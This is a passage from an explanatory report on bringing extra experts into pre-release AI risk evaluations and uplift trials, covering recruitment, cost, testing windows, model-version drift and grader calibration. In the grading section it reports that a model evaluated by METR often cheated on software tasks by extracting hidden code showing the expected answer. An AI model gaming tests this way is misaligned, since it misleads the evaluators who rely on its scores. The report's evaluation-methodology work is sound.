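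This policy can fail when discoveries overlap. In one of their examples, the first expert always finds flaw A. The second finds A 40% of the time, flaw B 40% of the time, and nothing useful otherwise. The third is like the second but finds flaw C instead of B. If there is time for only two questions, the policy asks the first expert and then one of the others, and finds 1.40 flaws on average. Asking the second and third experts finds slightly more, 1.44 on average, so the best pair can leave out the best individual expert.

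The algorithm suits experts that a computer can consult thousands of times. With four human experts who have each answered five questions, the bonus from the paper's proof would be almost 4, while the chance it adjusts can never exceed 1, so the algorithm would mostly consult the experts in turn. For a small panel, the useful lessons are to look at what each expert has found that nobody else has, and not to give up on a field after one unproductive session.

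### When the same names keep coming up

All these calculations assume the organisers know whom they could hire. A common way to find out is referral sampling, in which each expert suggests others. Researchers often stop when new people add little, a point known as saturation.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, used referrals to find people who had run uplift studies. They started with researchers from ten studies found in a literature search, staff at four large AI developers, and researchers from other studies that two team members knew about. At the end of each interview, they asked for one or two more names. They contacted 53 people and interviewed 16, or 30% (the paper gives 32%). Later referrals often named people already on the list, which the team took as a sign that they had nearly run out of people they could reach. Later interviews also raised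 few new themes, though the team did not formally analyze saturation.

The repeated names could mean that the list was nearly complete. Uplift studies are new, few people have run one, and an interviewee described the field as "still kind of small". But people mostly recommend colleagues they know, so the referrals could also have stayed within one group of acquaintances. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 worked for institutions based in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company, despite several attempts to reach more.

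The starting list makes a closed circle more plausible. The ten studies from the literature search covered subjects such as teaching and legal work, not biological weapons, yet six of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews concerned biology. The search had therefore missed much of the field, and the researchers relied on their own contacts, the developers and referrals to find it. They could have missed anyone outside those networks, however many interviews they did.

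Repeated names suggest that the researchers knew of most people in the network, but 37 of the 53 did not take part. The company staff who didn't reply may have faced problems that university researchers never see, such as pressure to finish before a release. Hearing the same themes from the 16 interviewees is therefore weak evidence of what the other 37 would have said.

One test would be to build a second list from a different starting point, such as contractors named in companies' safety reports or speakers at conferences outside the United States. Suppose the second list has 20 people. If 15 of them are among the original 53, the estimated total is 53 × 20 / 15, or about 71 experts, and if only five are, it is 212. These numbers are invented, and the estimate would be too low if both lists drew on the same contacts.

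If three virologists all recommend the same two colleagues, a panel's organiser will probably gain little by asking a fourth virologist for names. But the organiser has to ask people in other fields to find out whether the panel needs someone other than a virologist.

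## What does a late addition cost, and can its results be compared?

The rule for hiring another expert weighs the value of their work against their fee and any delay. It doesn't account for the risk that the newcomer's results may not be comparable with those the panel has already produced. AI assessments provide some figures on time and money, but the methods for comparing late results come mostly from clinical trials, so it is only a reasonable guess that they would work for expert panels.

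### Money and staff

METR's account of the Active Site trial gives the clearest figures. The trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. Before the laboratory work began, they had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit the 153 novices. The price was not unusual, since METR puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. METR argues that the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of talented people, especially those who can run the operations.

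The trial cost about $12,400 per participant, but adding one more would have cost much less because most of the costs were fixed. Time would have been the harder problem, since participants had 39 sessions and someone who joined at the 28th would have had only 12 left. Giving that person all 39 sessions would have meant keeping the laboratory open for more than five extra weeks.

Specialists are harder to add than novices. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that people with narrow technical knowledge were difficult or expensive to recruit. One researcher, who had studied how AI affects legal work, settled for law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Adding a specialist late as a reviewer is much cheaper than adding one as a participant, since a reviewer may need only an hour or two to answer a question about one transcript.

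### Time before release

Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and releasing it, according to METR. Outside evaluators get only part of that time. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Some developers and evaluators disclose how long testing lasted, and *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects their statements.

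| Model | Evaluator | Testing period | Disclosed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic's system card |
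| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI's system card |

Many other models had outside testing of undisclosed length, so these periods may not be typical. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also found that evaluators get days rather than weeks.

An organiser would struggle to find, hire and brief a stranger in any of these periods. British banks take about six weeks to hire their testing firms under CBEST, twice the longest period in the table. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model. If late recruits usually miss the deadline, there is no advantage in holding places in reserve.

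Besides hiring, adding a specialist late may require the developer to agree confidentiality terms, screen the newcomer, set up restricted accounts and assign employees to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may have few people with the experience to do this, and those people may be busy. They suggest standard terms and a single employee who handles all contact with evaluators. A specialist who needs to see classified information about weapons must also have a government security clearance, which can take months to get.

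Uplift studies need an ethics board's approval too, and adding participants changes the plan the board approved. Approving the change can be quick once the board knows the study. Active Site's researchers amended their protocol on the second day of laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues report that the board approved every amendment. A specialist who only reads transcripts is not a study subject, so recruiting one should raise fewer questions.

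Sometimes the evaluator has the right people but cannot get access to the model. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* that neither company would give the UK's AI Security Institute access to new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Its November report on Mythos 5.2 includes tests by the Institute, so the refusals did not extend to every later model.

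Longer-term access should make late additions faster. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, from February to March and from August to October.

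An evaluator who already works inside the company can follow up a surprising result the same day. But if they needed an outside radiochemist, the company would presumably still have to approve one.

### Would a newcomer slow the work down?

The software engineer Frederick Brooks argued in the 1970s that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people already doing the work have to train the newcomers, and a larger team has more communication to manage. Adding a sixth person to a team of five raises the number of pairs who might need to talk from 10 to 15. The evidence for "Brooks's law" is mixed, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

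Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, studied 201 open-source software projects with more than 100,000 developers. Developers each produced less in larger teams, and changes in how they collaborated could explain the drop. Other studies of similar data had found that productivity rises with team size, but the paper showed that poor choices of data and measures can wrongly produce that result.

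A larger team can get more done even if each person is less productive. If five people each work at 90% of the speed they would in a team of four, together they do the work of 4.5. The study compared teams of different sizes, not projects with and without late recruits, so it doesn't test Brooks's claim.

A simulation by Hsia and colleagues, described in *Teaching Theorizing in Software Engineering Research* (2024), suggested that every project can still meet its deadline if enough people join before a certain point. *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law* (2019) proposes that the psychology of how groups develop also contributes to the delay from adding people late, and calls for researchers to test this on real projects.

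As an invented example, suppose a new tester joining an AI assessment needs three days of training from an experienced tester, who has to stop work to provide it. If d days remain, the newcomer does d − 3 days of work and the experienced tester loses three, so the team gains only if more than six days remain. With the three working days that the UK Institute had for Opus 4.6, the team would lose three days of the experienced tester's work and the newcomer would do none. With 15 working days, the team would gain nine days of work.

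This calculation suits a team that only needs more people to do the same kind of work. A specialist with knowledge the rest of the team lacks can be worth adding even if the team gets less done overall. Someone who reads a few transcripts independently also needs little training and adds little communication.

### When the model has changed

An expert who joins late may test a different version of the model than everyone else. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 during its eight days, and Apollo Research received two versions of Opus 4.6 two days apart. If a newcomer gets more out of the second version than the panel got out of the first, the cause could be the person or the model.

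Models can also change without notice. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher who, while running a cybersecurity study, noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests. The developer had updated it, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues describe nine challenges and rate only this one as native to language models, with little precedent in other kinds of trial.

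A change does less harm if it reaches everyone at once. In the Active Site trial, all the participants with AI got GPT-5 at session 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 at session 35. The comparison with the internet group stayed fair, although it measured the effect of a changing set of models. If the researchers had added a second batch of participants at session 28, they would have had GPT-5 from their first day. Any difference between the batches could then have come from the better model.

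Clinical researchers have a similar problem when they add a new drug to a trial that is already running. *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* (Cohen, Todd and colleagues, 2015) explains that doing so keeps the trial up to date and can save time and money. But some patients in the control group, who take the standard treatment, joined before the new drug was available, and patients' results may have improved since then for other reasons. *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* (Lee and Wason, 2020) uses simulations to examine whether researchers should compare the new drug with all the controls or only with concurrent ones, who joined after the trial added the drug. Results drifted steadily over time in some simulations and jumped in others.

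The choice can make a large difference in an uplift study. Suppose 18 of 60 people with only the internet complete a task in the first round (30%). Months later, the organisers recruit 40 more people and randomly give half of them a new model. Of the 20 with the model, 12 succeed (60%). Of the 20 without it, 9 succeed (45%), which is more than in the first round, perhaps because someone has since published a better guide online.

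| Comparison group | Success without the model | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier participants only | 30% | 30 points |
| Earlier and later participants | 34% | 26 points |
| Later participants only | 45% | 15 points |

The 15-point estimate is the fairest, but its 95% margin of error is about 31 points either way, compared with 24 for an estimate that uses all 80 people without the model. A late group large enough to give a useful answer may therefore cost almost as much as a new study.

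Red teaming usually has no control group working without a model. Instead, one of the original testers could repeat some earlier prompts on the version the newcomer is using. If the original tester also gets better answers than before, the model has probably changed.

Researchers in the interviews wanted developers to keep fixed versions of their models available throughout a study, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends fixing the version. This keeps results comparable, but the company may no longer plan to release the version tested. When time is short, an expert who joins late should spend most of it on the version closest to release and use the old one only for a few shared tasks.

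### When the newcomer grades differently

The same work can get very different scores under different rules. METR (2026) found an extreme case when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that showed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A late grader who followed a different rule from the rest could have changed the result greatly.

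Written rules can prevent that kind of disagreement, but some graders are still more generous than others. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that graders practise together, score work without knowing which group produced it, and meet a minimum level of agreement, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70. It also advises researchers to check whether graders' standards change over time.

Anchor items, which both the earlier and later graders score, can measure the remaining difference between their scores. For example, a newcomer could score three plans that the panel has already graded.

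| Plan | Panel's score | Newcomer's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 1 |

On average, the newcomer scores plans 0.83 higher than the panel does. If the newcomer gives a new plan a 6, the organisers subtract 0.83 to estimate that the panel would have given it about 5.2.

With only three anchors, this estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from about 0.1 to 1.6. The estimate for a single new plan is even less certain, because the newcomer's gap varies from plan to plan. The panel might have given this plan a score anywhere from 3.7 to 6.6. Twelve anchors with the same average gap and spread would narrow that range to 4.5 to 5.8. All these figures assume that the gaps follow a bell curve, which three plans are too few to check.

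Subtracting the same amount from every score may also be wrong. The newcomer's scores for the anchors span 2 points and the panel's span only 1.5, so the newcomer may be stretching the scale as well as shifting it. Stretching makes no difference to a 6, which is in the middle of the newcomer's scores. But a 9 would become 8.2 if the organisers subtracted the average gap, and 7.4 if they fitted a straight line to the three anchors. The anchors should therefore include some very good and very bad plans.

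Correcting the newcomer's scores could also remove the knowledge the organisers hired her for. A radiochemist might give a plan a 7 because she knows that a step the panel thought impossible is routine. If the organisers lowered her score to match the panel's scale, they would be mistaking her knowledge for lenient scoring. They can reduce this risk by choosing anchors that do not depend on her specialty, such as plans for ordinary laboratory work. If she scores those as the panel did but gives higher scores in radiochemistry, she may well have noticed something the others missed, and she should explain it in writing.

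The organisers should mix the anchors in with new plans and hide the earlier scores. At least one original grader should also score the new plans, so that someone has graded in both rounds. The same grader can rescore a few old plans. If they now give a 4 to a plan they once gave a 5, the original panel's standards may have changed too, and its scores need checking as well as the newcomer's.

### When a result prompts the recruitment

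Organisers who add an expert because of a surprisingly low score will probably see a higher score next time, even if the expert contributes nothing. Some of the low score was bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose an assessment sets ten tasks in each of six fields, and the model has a 50% chance of completing any of them. By luck alone, the lowest-scoring field will average about 3 out of 10. The organisers blame poor elicitation, bring in a specialist for that field and set ten new tasks. The average score is now 5, so the specialist appears to have raised the success rate from 30% to 50%, but actually had no effect. The organisers could discover this by having one of the original testers try the new tasks, because that tester would also average 5.

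The choice of when to recruit can also bias the overall conclusion. If a company calls in another chemist whenever a result looks dangerous but never when one looks safe, only the alarming results can be overturned. Adding chemists until one finds a danger will instead eventually produce a false alarm. If each chemist independently has a 5% chance of raising one, the chance that at least one of five will is 23%.

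Adding treatments to a clinical trial creates more chances for a false positive in the same way. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* (Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate the chance of at least one false positive across the whole trial. If two independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the overall chance is almost 10%. Researchers can bring the overall chance back down by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison.

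Organisers of AI assessments should be careful about copying this correction. A stricter standard reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real danger, which is usually the worse mistake. They could keep the ordinary standard, state how many comparisons the assessment included, and have a second person check each alarm.

### Registering a trigger

*Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* covers trials whose researchers plan from the start to add a treatment but do not have to fix the date. The organisers of an AI assessment could similarly leave open which expert they will add, as long as they write down what would make them add one.

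*Principles and Guidelines* similarly recommends that researchers set numerical thresholds in advance for when to review a study, pause enrolment or stop, and that they keep a dated log of their decisions about data quality. A trigger for recruiting experts would extend the idea to staffing. The guidelines are new and still need pilot testing, so there is no evidence yet that following them improves research.

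A useful trigger specifies the evidence, the threshold, the response and the person responsible. For example, if two testers independently mark at least 3 of the first 40 transcripts as beyond the panel's knowledge, the head of the assessment will book a specialist in that field within two working days, for up to 16 hours. The organisers would register this rule and its date before the first probe. A public registry might reveal which dangers worry them, so for sensitive subjects they could leave a copy with an outside evaluator instead.

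The trigger for adding experts should not depend on whether people with the model are doing better than people without it. Active Site's researchers changed their pass marks before learning who had used a model, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour either group. A trigger based on the number of transcripts the panel can't judge has the same advantage. A rule to add experts if the study finds no uplift lacks that advantage, because only that result would be re-examined.

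The organisers should report the late expert's results separately. *Principles and Guidelines* discourages researchers from changing a measure partway through a study, but says that those who have to should report both the original and revised analyses. A panel would therefore report its original result, the late expert's unadjusted result, and a combined result with any correction from the anchors. Readers could then see how much the conclusion depends on the correction. METR did much the same for GPT-5.6 Sol when it published all three estimates and said it considered none of them robust.

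### The cost of going without

An organiser who adds nobody avoids all these problems, but the assessment may then miss something dangerous. Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access and short testing periods make this more likely, because evaluators need time to design tests for a particular model, fix the ones that don't work and run them again. They base this on earlier research and discussions with experts, and did not measure how many dangers short tests miss.

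Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. This was more honest than giving a reassuring conclusion without enough evidence, but it meant that Anthropic released the model without Apollo's judgement of the risks.

Losing a clean comparison is often a smaller problem than missing a finding that others could check. Comparability matters more if the late expert provides only a score, or if the organisers want to know whether a new model gives more uplift than its predecessor.

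How much it matters that an expert is missing also depends on whether the company can reverse the release. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each model. If a trial finds a problem with a model that runs only on the company's own computers, the company can still tighten its safeguards. METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in such cases if misuse is unlikely, so a specialist who misses the release date could still do useful work. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot take them back, so it has a much stronger reason to delay the release until the missing expert has finished.
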